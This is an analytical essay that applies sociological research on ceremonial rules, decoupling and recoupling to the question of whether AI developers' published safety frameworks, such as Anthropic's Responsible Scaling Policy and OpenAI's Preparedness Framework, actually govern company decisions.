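# How rules and committees adopted for show come to bind an organisation, and whether AI safety policies can do the same

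## How organisations adopt rules for show

Many organisations keep policies, offices and committees that have little effect on their work. A company may publish an ethics code that no manager consults, or appoint a safety officer whose advice nobody has to take. A policy, office or committee adopted mainly to look legitimate is called a *ceremonial structure*. Sociologists call the lasting gap between formal policy and actual practice *decoupling*. Occasionally the gap closes because people start doing what the policy requires, which is called *recoupling*. This matters for AI because the companies building the most capable systems have written safety policies for themselves since 2023, and outsiders disagree about how far those policies govern what the companies do.

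### Meyer and Rowan's argument

Most later work on decoupling starts from a theoretical paper by two Stanford sociologists, Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). At the time, most theorists followed Max Weber in holding that organisations create charts, job titles and procedures because these help coordinate complicated work. But field studies repeatedly found that staff often broke the rules, managers made decisions that nobody carried out, and inspection was too vague to coordinate much. Coordination therefore could not fully explain why formal structure was so widespread.

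Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations copy much of their structure from what society expects a proper organisation to have. For example, people expect a large firm to have a personnel department and a university to have a history department. Public opinion, professional training, the law and the courts' idea of negligence all push organisations towards the expected form. Meyer and Rowan call these expectations "myths" because people take them for granted as the right way to do things, whether or not anyone has checked that they improve the work. The term does not imply that the expectations are false.

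Employees, funders and government agencies trust an organisation that has the expected structure, and are more willing to join it or give it money. An organisation without it looks negligent, which raises its insurance premiums and legal liability. The paper's examples include No Smoking signs, which a building needs whether or not anyone enforces them, and econometric forecasts, which reassure a firm's investors even if nobody reads or believes them.

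Rules adopted for show cause trouble when an organisation has to work under them. For example, an education authority may require a school to adopt a new reading curriculum. The authority wrote it for pupils in general, so it may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. It takes up time and money that the teachers would rather spend otherwise, and it may also clash with another programme that a different body requires. The school could refuse, and lose standing and funds. It could follow the curriculum rigidly and shut out everyone who complains, until parents and staff lose patience. It could admit that the curriculum exists only on paper, which would defeat the purpose of having it. Or it could promise to do things properly next year, which would concede that this year's arrangement is improper.

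On Meyer and Rowan's account, such a school tends to keep its formal policies separate from its teaching. The head adopts the curriculum, orders the books and names a coordinator, while the teachers teach much as they did before. This is possible because managers leave the work to trained professionals and don't watch them do it, goals remain vague, and nobody collects figures on results that might embarrass the school.

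Inspection would expose the gap, so the school keeps it to a minimum or turns it into a ritual. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies accept certificates and plans at face value, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan deny that this is fraud. People who have publicly committed themselves to the school also work hard, often outside the rules, to make the teaching go well. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether such organisations serve society worse than tightly controlled ones.

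The theory fits best where outsiders find results hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect each car a factory makes, but they have no comparable way to test a school leaver. The paper contains propositions rather than data, and the evidence came later, much of it from case studies. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of this literature, describes an American liberal arts college that issued policies mirroring affirmative action law while the officer in charge kept wide latitude over hiring. It also describes a radical reform at Swedish Rail, where managers expected near chaos but found that the trains and the operational supervisors carried on almost undisturbed. Cases like these show that decoupling happens, but not how common it is or why one organisation does it and another does not.

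### Whose interests decoupling serves

Nobody in the school example is behaving especially badly, but *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) argues that decoupling protects the people in charge.

One study covered share buybacks at large American companies in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Investors worried that executives were spending spare cash on acquisitions and perks. A buyback plan, in which the board authorises the company to purchase its own shares, signalled that the cash would go back to shareholders. But the plan did not oblige the company to buy any. Companies in the sample adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years, and many then bought only a fraction of the authorised shares.

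Westphal and Zajac scored each chief executive's power over the board, using measures such as the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. Firms with more powerful chief executives carried out less of the share buybacks they had announced. A firm was also more likely to leave its plan unexecuted if its directors sat on the boards of other companies that had done so, and this effect was stronger under a powerful chief executive. The direct effect of power was small in their main regression. A one-standard-deviation increase in power was associated with a drop of roughly 0.4 percentage points in the share of authorised stock bought back in a year, where the average was 9%.

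Investors did little to discourage any of this. Westphal and Zajac had earlier studied executive incentive plans, 54% of which never led to a grant of shares. They found that the stock market's favourable reaction to a plan could last even when the company did not implement it. In the buyback data, companies with more institutional shareholders implemented less of their buyback plans, although institutional investors were among those demanding accountability. Westphal and Zajac suggest that these investors cared about the formal signs of good governance and found it hard to sell their large stakes.

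The two explanations are compatible, and Westphal and Zajac present theirs as an addition to the older one, but they point to different remedies. If teachers ignore a curriculum because it does not suit their pupils, they may follow a better one, but if executives ignore a plan because they would lose their discretion, someone else needs enough power to take it away. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also review studies which found that organisations decouple more when they distrust whoever is pressing them to adopt a practice or doubt that it works, and that companies are more reluctant to decouple when close ties to a government mean that officials may be watching.

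### A rule that people follow and that still fails

Teachers can follow a new curriculum page by page without the children reading any better. Practice then matches policy, but the school has missed its aim. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends. They argue that it has become more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice, as demands for accountability push organisations to carry out policies they might once have left on paper. They say these organisations become more complex internally, constantly reform themselves, and often divert resources from their core goals. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, give the example of a research consortium whose partners put substantial resources into a joint project but failed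 to reach its goal.

An AI developer could have the same problem if it ran every test in its safety policy and the tests missed a dangerous ability. That worry is serious, but it is separate from the question of how a rule adopted for show comes to bind, which concerns the gap between policy and practice. In this report, "decoupling" without a qualifier means that gap.

### What AI developers have adopted

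A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

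In their basic form, AI safety policies require stated safeguards if a model reaches a set level of ability, called a *capability threshold*. The plainest example is the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which has two levels. OpenAI defines High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open up new routes. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical while still in development, the safeguards must be in place during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

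In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its Preparedness Framework that explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and repeats the central rule that the company does not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels.

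Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds:

| If a model could... | Anthropic plans to... |
| --- | --- |
| significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | keep or improve its current protections, including automated filters on dangerous exchanges, access controls, bug bounties and security measures |
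| stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of that kind | extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst threats |
| plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, in a setting where people rely on it heavily | describe the model's abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in published reports |
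| replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | log and analyse all critical development work, run ambitious security projects, test the model's behaviour systematically and submit its reports to outside review |

Anthropic pairs each plan with a recommendation for the whole industry, usually that a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not cause the catastrophe in question. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to meet that standard regardless of what its competitors do.

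AI developers have set up posts and committees to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy and rules on what its wording means. The officer and the chief executive sign off the Risk Reports, which Anthropic has promised to publish every three to six months, and send them to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a separate body that the company briefs on risk, and it can call for an outside review.

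Anthropic's employees can also report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and can send the report to someone other than the officer in charge. The board receives an update on these reports each quarter. Anthropic (2026) announced in March that it had widened its reporting channels so that staff can also ask informally about a possible violation.

### Whether the frameworks are ceremonial

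Much of this resembles the school, with its published programme, a named person in charge, and a result that outsiders cannot easily check. AI safety is closer to schooling than to car-making in how hard its results are to check, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevented.

The main argument for calling the frameworks ceremonial is that they leave so much to the developers' own judgement. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases, the board can amend the policy, and the outside firm that reviews compliance about once a year checks only procedure, not substance. In his AI newsletter commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the 2026 version broke promises that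 many people had relied on for important decisions, and that its basic design principle is flexibility. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he was equally unimpressed by OpenAI's reasons for dropping persuasion from the risks it tracks. He still expects Anthropic's policy to have some influence on what the company chooses to do.

Anthropic's record of compliance can be used to argue either that its safety policy is for show or that it binds the company. In October 2024 Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of the policy in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. A company that kept the policy only for show would probably not have reported a three-day delay. But Anthropic responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six,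 to avoid rushed work, which brought the rule closer to its existing practice.

In its assessment of the 2026 rewrite, GovAI argues that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. This is a fair answer to the charge of pretence, but a weaker one to people who wanted the company to keep its original commitment.

It is hard to settle whether if-then rules are ceremonial, because a sincere developer and a cynical one can behave alike until a model comes near a threshold. The best argument against calling them ceremonial therefore comes from cases where a model has come near one. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced the protections in the top row of the table, and it cites this as proof that the standard was feasible.

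On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, though other work on the model could continue. It also monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. This is the company's own account, but if it is accurate, a threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance interrupted work inside the company, which a purely ceremonial rule would not have done.

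## What it means for a ceremonial rule to start binding

OpenAI's pause over Astra was one episode, and a company can follow its policy once and ignore it the next time. It therefore helps to specify what has to change before a rule counts as binding.

Recoupling is the process by which practice comes to follow policy. Scholars have studied it far less than decoupling. De Bree and Stoopendaal, in *De- and recoupling and public regulation*, treat it as the reverse of decoupling and remark that little is known about it. Cleckner and Hallett (2022), in *Inhabited Institutionalism*, describe it as a change from a loose to a tight connection between an ideal and daily work.

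That wording makes recoupling a matter of degree, and the degree can differ between rules in the same organisation. A school might enforce its attendance rules strictly and never check whether anyone uses the reading curriculum. The literature review *Loose and tight coupling in educational organizations* (2018) cites the view that education systems often can't be classed simply as tightly or loosely coupled. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular rule binds than whether a whole organisation has recoupled.

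"Recoupling" suggests that policy and practice once matched, diverged and then matched again. But a company that published an ethics code for show has never followed it. The sociologist András Tilcsik, who studied a post-communist government agency, drops the "re-" for this reason. His objection is reasonable, but "recoupling" is the more familiar word, so here it covers both cases. The difference can still matter in practice. If an organisation used to follow a rule, some of its staff may remember how, whereas if it never did, someone has to work out what following the rule would involve.

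### A test

A rule bound a decision if three things are true:

- The people making the decision consulted the rule.
- Without the rule, they would have decided differently.
- Following the rule cost the organisation something, such as money, time or a customer.

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on Monday. Its safety policy requires a working filter for questions about biological weapons. A manager checks the policy on Friday, finds that the filter isn't ready and delays the release for three weeks, during which a competitor wins a large contract. The policy bound that decision. It would not have bound the decision if the engineers were going to miss Monday anyway because of an unrelated bug, even if the company later gave the policy as its reason.

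A rule counts as consulted if it was part of someone's reasoning at some stage, even if nobody opened the document. Experienced staff may know what the policy requires and plan around it months ahead, so nobody mentions it when the decision is made. Consultation is usually the easiest condition to check, but it is also the weakest evidence that a rule binds, because people can consult a rule and then do what they had always intended.

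The most important condition, that the organisation decides differently because of the rule, is also the hardest to establish, since nobody can observe what it would have decided without the rule. The best evidence is usually a plan that predates any discussion of the rule, or a record of someone senior arguing for the other choice and losing. Comparing the organisation with similar ones that lack the rule also helps, though they may differ in other ways.

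Sometimes a decision has two sufficient reasons. For example, a policy may forbid a release that the company's lawyers would have blocked anyway. Strictly, the policy then fails the test, because removing it would have changed nothing. But this case can't show whether the policy is ceremonial, because the policy might have stopped the release if the lawyers had not objected.

A similar problem arises when everyone at a developer sincerely cares about safety, because they may make the cautious choice with or without a written policy. This may well be better than a rule that has to force people, for as long as those who care are in charge. The difference between their sincerity and a binding rule shows when they leave, or when the cautious choice becomes much more expensive.

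The requirement that the organisation give something up is the most open to objection. A rule about which form to use can change what people do without any sacrifice, and in ordinary speech it binds them. The definition requires a sacrifice because ceremonial structures exist to get organisations the credit for a rule without giving anything up. A change that involves no sacrifice is therefore weak evidence of what will happen when the rule gets in the way. The sacrifice should be judged by what the decision-makers expected at the time. If they expected a delayed release to hurt the organisation, it still counts even if it turns out to be good for sales.

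A rule can pass the test without being followed perfectly. Anthropic broke its policy when it ran tests three days late, but if the company would otherwise have tested much later or not at all, the policy still affected what it did. Similarly, a 30 mph speed limit has some force on a driver who does 33 but would have done 50 without the sign. An organisation can also comply perfectly with a rule that has no influence on it.

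One decision that passes the test shows that the rule bound once. Evidence that the organisation has recoupled would be a series of such decisions, preferably made under different managers and requiring different levels of sacrifice.

### Four things that look like recoupling

Conduct can match a rule by coincidence. Suppose one of the companies in Westphal and Zajac's study had bought back every share it said it would. The board might have felt bound by its announcement, or the shares might just have been cheap and the company had spare cash. The record would show full compliance either way. An executive might also credit a rule deliberately, by citing the safety policy as the reason for cancelling a failing product because it sounds better than poor sales.

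An organisation can also close the gap between rule and practice by rewriting the rule to fit what it already does. Anthropic did this, at least in part, when it lengthened the interval between its tests. There may be good reasons for such a change, and the new rule may go on to bind. But the amendment itself isn't recoupling, because practice hasn't changed. Detecting this requires comparing versions of the policy as well as measuring the gap.

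Paperwork is harder to judge because it does take work. A committee may require a ten-page risk assessment for every project, and staff may spend weeks completing these assessments, while every project goes ahead as planned. The organisation has consulted the rule and spent staff time on it, but it hasn't made a different decision. This differs from means-ends decoupling, where the rule does change what people do but the change fails to achieve the rule's purpose.

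Some rules, however, require only paperwork. Anthropic's plan for models capable of sabotage, for instance, is mostly to publish reports. Such a rule should be judged by whether it changes what the company discloses, not by whether it stops a release, since it doesn't require the company to stop one. It binds if the company publishes something embarrassing that it would otherwise have kept to itself.

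Finally, an organisation may obey a rule only while doing so is easy. Restaurant cooks may wear gloves all afternoon and take them off when the evening rush begins, so an inspector who came at three o'clock would find full compliance. An AI developer might likewise finish every safety test on schedule while it is comfortably ahead of its competitors, and start cutting the tests short when it falls behind. Early compliance may show that the rule has some effect, since the cooks might not have worn gloves at all without it. But it is poor evidence of what happens under pressure, when people are most likely to cut corners.

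An organisation would probably abandon any rule if following it meant giving up enough. It is therefore more useful to ask how much the organisation has already given up to follow a rule than whether the rule binds absolutely. Observers of AI companies can see that a release was late, but they usually cannot tell what the company lost by delaying or whether it had another reason to delay.

### Hard cases

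A committee that has reviewed two hundred proposals and never refused one may be a rubber stamp, but it may also be constraining what staff do. Staff may know what it would reject and not submit it, or members may send weak proposals back for changes until they are acceptable.

The number of refusals doesn't show whether a committee binds the organisation or is only ceremonial. To find out, someone would have to compare the first drafts of proposals with the approved versions, and ask staff what they had dropped or never written up. If the drafts were approved unchanged and nobody can name an abandoned project, the committee is probably ceremonial. But if it has only seen easy cases, nobody knows whether it would bind in a hard one.

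If no model has reached a capability threshold, nobody has yet had to make the decision that the rule governs, so the developer has neither kept its promise nor broken it. It would be wrong on that ground to call the rule ceremonial or to credit the developer with following it. One might still want to check that the rule would work if a model did reach the threshold.

The equivalent check is to look at what the policy requires before a model reaches the threshold. The developer has to test the model well enough to reveal what it can do, and may have to build security, which takes money and engineers away from other work. These requirements involve actual decisions, and the test applies to each of them.

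If the developer itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold, as OpenAI does, then under pressure it can avoid adding safeguards without breaking its promise, by finding that the model falls just short. Borderline cases are therefore especially useful for judging whether the rule binds. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 and OpenAI's treatment of Astra are both informative because each company acted before it was certain that the threshold had been reached.

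On this test, the Astra episode is decent evidence, though not proof, of a rule that binds. OpenAI's announcement cites the Critical level, so the company consulted the rule. The pause presumably set the company back, although it is unclear by how much. The evidence is weakest on whether OpenAI would have acted differently without the rule. A company that suspects its new model can break into well-defended systems has good reason to tighten its own security, whatever its published policy. The written threshold probably affected when OpenAI acted and how much it did, but the public account can't establish that.

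### A school where accountability became real

The best-known study of recoupling, sociologist Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), examines what happens when an organisation starts to practise an ideal it had honoured mainly in form. Hallett spent two years doing ethnographic research at an urban elementary school in the United States, which he called Costen. He watched people at work and talked to them to see how a policy changed daily routines and what people made of the change. Recoupling went badly there.

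The ideal at Costen was accountability, the belief that schools and teachers should answer for their results and meet common standards. It was a popular idea in American education and an official demand on schools. Costen had formally committed to accountability while its teachers largely ran their own classrooms, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

Then a new principal arrived, whom Hallett called Mrs Kox, and she took accountability seriously. She monitored classrooms and pressed teachers to follow procedures they had been able to treat as a formality. She could now question practices that each teacher had settled privately. The official policy hadn't changed much, but someone with authority over the teachers now expected them to act on it.

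The teachers called what followed "turmoil". Hallett treated the word as a description of their experience, not just a complaint about a demanding boss. They had known what a good day's teaching looked like, what the principal would leave to them and what to expect from one week to the next. Enforcement made all of this uncertain. The teachers came to remember the years before Kox as a time of order, and they opposed her. Hallett and Emily Meanwell, quoted in Carrigan's *Inhabited institutionalism*, write that policies that seemed rational acquired an irrational meaning as teachers and administrators dealt with one another.

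Some of the opposition was quiet. A companion paper, *Gossip at Work* (Hallett, Harger and Eder, 2009), analyses videotapes of gossip in formal school meetings. It identifies four indirect ways of speaking that made gossip ambiguous, and seven ways of avoiding gossip by steering the conversation elsewhere. A teacher could, for instance, praise the previous principal and leave everyone to draw the comparison with the current one. A manager finds such resistance hard to answer because nobody has openly refused to do anything.

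Costen passes the test fairly clearly. The principal invoked accountability, teachers changed how they worked, and the school lost trust and goodwill. The counterfactual is also easier to judge than at an AI company, because Hallett could compare what teachers did under Kox with their accounts of how they had worked before. The burden fell largely on the teachers, who had lost their discretion, and much less on whoever had first adopted accountability to satisfy outsiders.

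The change was also abrupt. Costen already had the formal commitment in place, so a new principal could begin enforcing it without first winning an argument about whether the school should have it. Decoupling can last for years, but an unused rule may still be closer to taking effect than it looks, because recoupling need not build up gradually through small acts of compliance.

The cause of the turmoil is less clear. Accountability may have suited the school badly, as Meyer and Rowan would expect of a rule written for schools in general. Or the rule may have been reasonable and Kox may have enforced it badly. Teachers who lose their independence also have a motive to describe the new regime as chaos. A study of one school under one new principal can't separate these explanations or establish whether pupils would have learned more under the old arrangement.

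It does show that closing the gap can create a conflict that the gap had been preventing. While accountability remained a formality, the school could satisfy outsiders without disturbing the teachers. Cleckner and Hallett make a similar point about diversity policies. If an organisation starts to carry one out in earnest, members of the dominant group may think it unfair, while the people it is meant to help may find the new practices inadequate. The organisation can then lose some of the legitimacy it adopted the policy to gain.

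A binding rule is not necessarily a good one. A safety policy could delay harmless releases while missing the dangerous ones, and it would still count as binding each time it delayed a product. Staff would then have good reason to resist it, but outsiders might find it hard to distinguish them from people who just wanted to ship.

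## New staff who take the rules seriously

The principal who made accountability real at Costen could give the teachers orders. New staff who believe in a neglected rule usually arrive with much less power. The best evidence that they can still make it bind comes from *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik's study of a post-communist government agency.

### An agency that hired people to run a formula for show

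The agency distributed public money, and in 1995 it adopted a formula for calculating each recipient's share from data. Such formulas leave officials little room to use their own judgement or do favours. But the agency had adopted this one for show, and nearly 40% of the funds bypassed it.

Although the formula was for show, the agency needed people to run it, and the young economists and statisticians it hired believed in the formula. At first this made little difference, because they were junior. In 1997 people who had joined before 1990 held all seven senior posts. As the older officials retired, the newcomers were promoted, and by 2007 people who had joined after 1995 held all but two of the senior posts. The agency applied the formula in full from 2005, and the share of funds that bypassed it fell below 3%.

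Tilcsik interviewed 17 of the 19 relevant officers and checked their accounts against documents. The case also includes a figure for the size of the gap, which most studies of decoupling lack. The case does well on the test in the previous section, because officials consulted the formula, money went where it would not otherwise have gone, and the agency's senior staff gave up discretion they had valued.

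Why the agency stopped bypassing the formula is less certain than the fact that it stopped. The reformers had won by the time of the study and may have exaggerated their own part. Much else also changed in the post-communist country over those ten years, and outside pressure to follow spending rules may have grown. Still, the agency was under enough pressure in 1995 to adopt the formula, and it went on bypassing it for a decade. Pressure alone doesn't explain why it stopped when it did, but the change in senior staff does.

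### Five steps, and what each one needs

The process has five steps. Each needs something to be true that could easily have been otherwise.

| Step | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The organisation adopts a rule for show | Outsiders want the rule and the people in charge don't |
| It hires specialists to look after the rule | Existing staff lack the skills to keep up appearances |
| The specialists believe in the rule | People with the right skills tend to have learned to value it |
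| The specialists reach senior posts | Older staff leave, and the organisation promotes the specialists instead of passing them over |
| They apply the rule to the real work | They still believe in it by then, and nobody with more power stops them |

The pretence undermined itself, because the agency needed competent people to make its formula look credible, and those people were the most likely to want to use it. An organisation that can keep up appearances without hiring such people may avoid the problem. Vo, Culié and Mounoud (2016), in *Microfoundations of decoupling*, cite fieldwork on recycling at American colleges, some of which added recycling to the duties of existing employees. Those employees took little interest, and the programmes consisted of some blue bins around campus.

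The sequence can also easily fail because it has many steps. Suppose an organisation has adopted a rule for show, and each of the four remaining steps has an independent 70% chance of happening. The rule then ends up binding about one time in four. The 70% is made up, but the example shows why one success is compatible with many failures that nobody wrote about.

Some new staff may carry out a rule simply because they don't realise that it is for show, even if they have no wish to reform the organisation. Managers rarely write down that a policy is a formality, and the job advertisement and training both describe it as real, so a newcomer who takes them at face value will start doing what the policy says. Such a newcomer is a weaker ally than someone who believes in the rule, though, because they might stop following it once a colleague explains that it is for show.

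### Why professional background matters

Retirement alone would probably not have changed the agency. If the agency had replaced its old officials with young people they had trained, the new officials might have kept bypassing the formula. The economists and statisticians had learned their idea of a good decision outside the agency.

The same thing happened on a larger scale at the US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams. Engineers had dominated the bureau since its founding in 1902. For more than 40 years it planned to build Orme Dam in central Arizona, which would have flooded most of the small Fort McDowell reservation, where the Yavapai people lived. Espeland (1994), in *Legally Mediated Identity*, traced the plan through the bureau's documents, which for the first 30 years did not mention the Yavapai as relevant to the decision.

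The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before doing anything that might significantly affect the environment. An agency has to compare several alternatives, including doing nothing, and predict the effects of each. It does not have to choose the one that is best for the environment. Espeland quotes the political scientist Serge Taylor's explanation for this. The law's sponsors weren't strong enough to change what agencies wanted, so they tried to change the information that went into decisions.

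The bureau first treated the law as a loophole to plug. Its 1972 impact statement on the wider water project left out the Yavapai. "How were we supposed to know that this law would matter?" one experienced manager asked Espeland. According to Espeland, the bureau's attitude changed after it learned that environmental groups could use the statements against it, and after the courts forced agencies to hire new kinds of employee to write them.

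The change was slow. In 1976 the bureau published its first statement devoted to Orme Dam. It included an analysis by outside consultants, who reasoned that the Yavapai tribe had survived earlier forced removals, so it would probably survive this one. The bureau later withdrew the statement, and in 1978 it began its largest and most expensive study yet. Planners, sociologists, biologists and decision experts designed and managed the study. The bureau had often left out information that was hard to quantify or that counted against building a dam. The law now prohibited this, and the new staff wanted the information because they thought a good decision required it.

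This is strong evidence that practice changed, since the paperwork from the first 30 years shows what the bureau did without the law. It is weaker evidence that the new staff caused the change, because the lawsuits came at the same time and the bureau hired the staff under pressure from the courts. Both were probably necessary, since a court can order an agency to consider how a dam affects the people living below it, but someone inside the agency has to know how to find out.

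Espeland knew these people well, having worked for a year as a social analyst on the study, and her account of them is not especially flattering. They were outsiders in an agency hostile to the law, and they needed authority, which they got by presenting their work as science. They adopted a decision model that gave each effect of each plan a score and a weight, so that all the effects, including the reduction in floods and the forced removal of the Yavapai, could go on one scale.

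Most of the Yavapai rejected the idea that anything could be traded for their land. "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother," one teenager said. The model also left out most of the record of earlier removals and broken promises, because it compared future consequences, and the past is the same whichever plan an agency picks. This omission made moving the Yavapai look more like moving anyone else.

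Dobbin (1999), reviewing Espeland's (1998) book about the case, *The Struggle for Water*, describes the old engineers and the new staff as having quite different ideas of what is rational, each tied to their profession. The engineers kept repeating the dam's technical merits. The new staff had learned to see controversy as something to settle by building consensus, and when the Yavapai said that their land was not for sale, the new staff took this as an attempt to bargain for more money.

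I think staff who start applying a rule that was adopted for show also decide what it means.

 

Economists, biologists and engineers handed the same law would probably have produced three different versions of compliance.

The bureau had still not built the dam by 1994, but the new staff may not have been the reason. In 1981 nearly 100 Yavapai, about a quarter of the community, marched 32 miles through the desert to the state capitol in protest, and that may have mattered more than the study. Espeland does not set out to explain why the dam was not built. The staff's influence also depends on the law they work under. A memo to employees from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) sets out a "streamlining" of environmental review, after the bureau's partners asked for faster decisions.

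### Whether putting someone in charge changes results

Two organisations are too few to show how often it helps to hire someone to look after a rule. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) is a much larger study of the many ways American employers have tried to get more women and black people into management. It combines a survey of 708 private workplaces with the yearly staffing figures they had sent to the federal government between 1971 and 2002, and compares each workplace before and after it adopted a programme.

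Three of the seven programmes in the study made somebody responsible for results: a full-time diversity officer or department, a diversity committee, and an affirmative action plan, which sets yearly goals and normally comes with an officer to pursue them. The others tried to change managers' attitudes or to give women and black employees better contacts. The table gives the average change in the odds that a manager came from each group.

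| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
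| Mentoring | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

Only committees and full-time staff were associated with gains for all three groups. Some of the other programmes worked better in workplaces that had put someone in charge. Training, for example, was associated with more white women in management in those workplaces, but not on average.

The gains were smaller than the percentage increases suggest. In the average workplace that appointed diversity staff, black women went from 1.4% of managers to an estimated 1.6%. The federal figures also count every job above first-line supervisor as management, so many of these gains may have been in its lower ranks.

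A company may also appoint a diversity officer because its leaders have just started to care about diversity, and those leaders might have produced the gains without the officer. Comparing a workplace with itself over time controls for its permanent features, but not for a change in its leaders' attitudes around the time of the appointment. Kalev and colleagues did control for the share of women and minorities in top management, which helps a little.

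Their explanation is simpler than Tilcsik's. When everyone is responsible for a goal but it is nobody's main job, managers busy with production quotas and budgets neglect it. Someone whose main job it is will keep raising it, and can do so without being a believer or waiting ten years for a promotion. This also suggests that such a person can get many small decisions changed but may not be able to win a large one.

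### When the staff change instead of the organisation

People who administer a rule work alongside the managers it is supposed to constrain, and may come to see things as the managers do. Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991), in *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, studied the internal procedures that employers offer as an alternative to going to court. In interviews, the people who ran these procedures tended to treat civil rights law as a general standard of fairness, much the same as good management. They wanted to restore smooth working relations, and often recast discrimination complaints as ordinary management problems.

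Suppose a woman complains that her manager denied her a promotion because of her sex. The complaint handler may blame poor communication and arrange a meeting between them. That might be kind and useful, and a handler with a broad idea of fairness can help people whom the law doesn't protect. But nobody has decided whether the manager broke the law, and that omission is harder to notice than open neglect because the handler can be acting in good faith.

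According to Dobbin, employers see significant decreases in the share of minority men and women in management after they create grievance procedures, and they rarely punish managers accused of discrimination. These results contrast sharply with the findings on diversity staff, which he co-wrote. One possible reason is that diversity staff track a number everyone can see, while a complaint handler has done well if the complaint goes away.

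Staff can also keep their beliefs but fail to change what others do. The company that Vo and colleagues studied had 40,000 employees and had roughly doubled in size through an acquisition. To reassure financial analysts, it adopted "knowledge management", a fashionable set of tools for sharing what employees know. It redesigned two existing websites as the official tools and created 14 posts, some part-time, for managers who were to get employees to use them, but hardly anyone did. One researcher spent a day there every two weeks for four years, then interviewed seven of these managers.

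Two of the seven, whom the researchers call missionaries, tried to put the policy into practice. They toured plants and lobbied the company's technical experts. Both eventually quit, one after a nervous breakdown. He asked how a young man with three years at the company could work with experts who had been there for twenty-five. Tilcsik's economists faced much the same problem, but their older colleagues retired.

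The other five stayed in the role and adapted to it. Two did as little as possible, and one kept sending updates without worrying whether anyone read them. The remaining two treated their colleagues as customers and advertised the website. Visits went up and their bosses were pleased, although it was unclear whether anyone was sharing more knowledge.

This is a problem for the promotion step in Tilcsik's model. The pair who won recognition had produced a figure their bosses liked, and the pair who most wanted the policy to work had left. If that is typical, an organisation will tend to promote the people who have accepted the pretence. A study of seven managers in one company can't show that it is typical, and knowledge management may not have been worth implementing anyway.

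### Safety staff at AI developers

The early steps of the model fit AI developers well. To find out whether its AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, a company needs biologists, security engineers and machine-learning researchers who know how to draw out the AI model's full ability. Many people who apply for such work were already worried about catastrophic risks from AI. So even a developer that wrote its safety framework purely for show would probably end up employing people who believed in it.

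AI safety researchers have a less distinctive background than the biologists at the Bureau of Reclamation. AI safety has no licence and no professional body that can expel a member, and many safety researchers trained in the same field as the colleagues who build the models. Colleagues listen to them because they can argue about the technical details, but their shared training also makes it easy for a company to move them to other work. OpenAI put Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist from MIT, in charge of its Preparedness team in 2023 and moved him to research on reasoning in July 2024. In December 2025 it was advertising for a new head of preparedness, and in February 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had hired one from Anthropic.

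OpenAI's willingness to keep filling the post is mildly encouraging. But someone who holds it for about a year has little time to build the standing that Tilcsik's economists gained over ten years.

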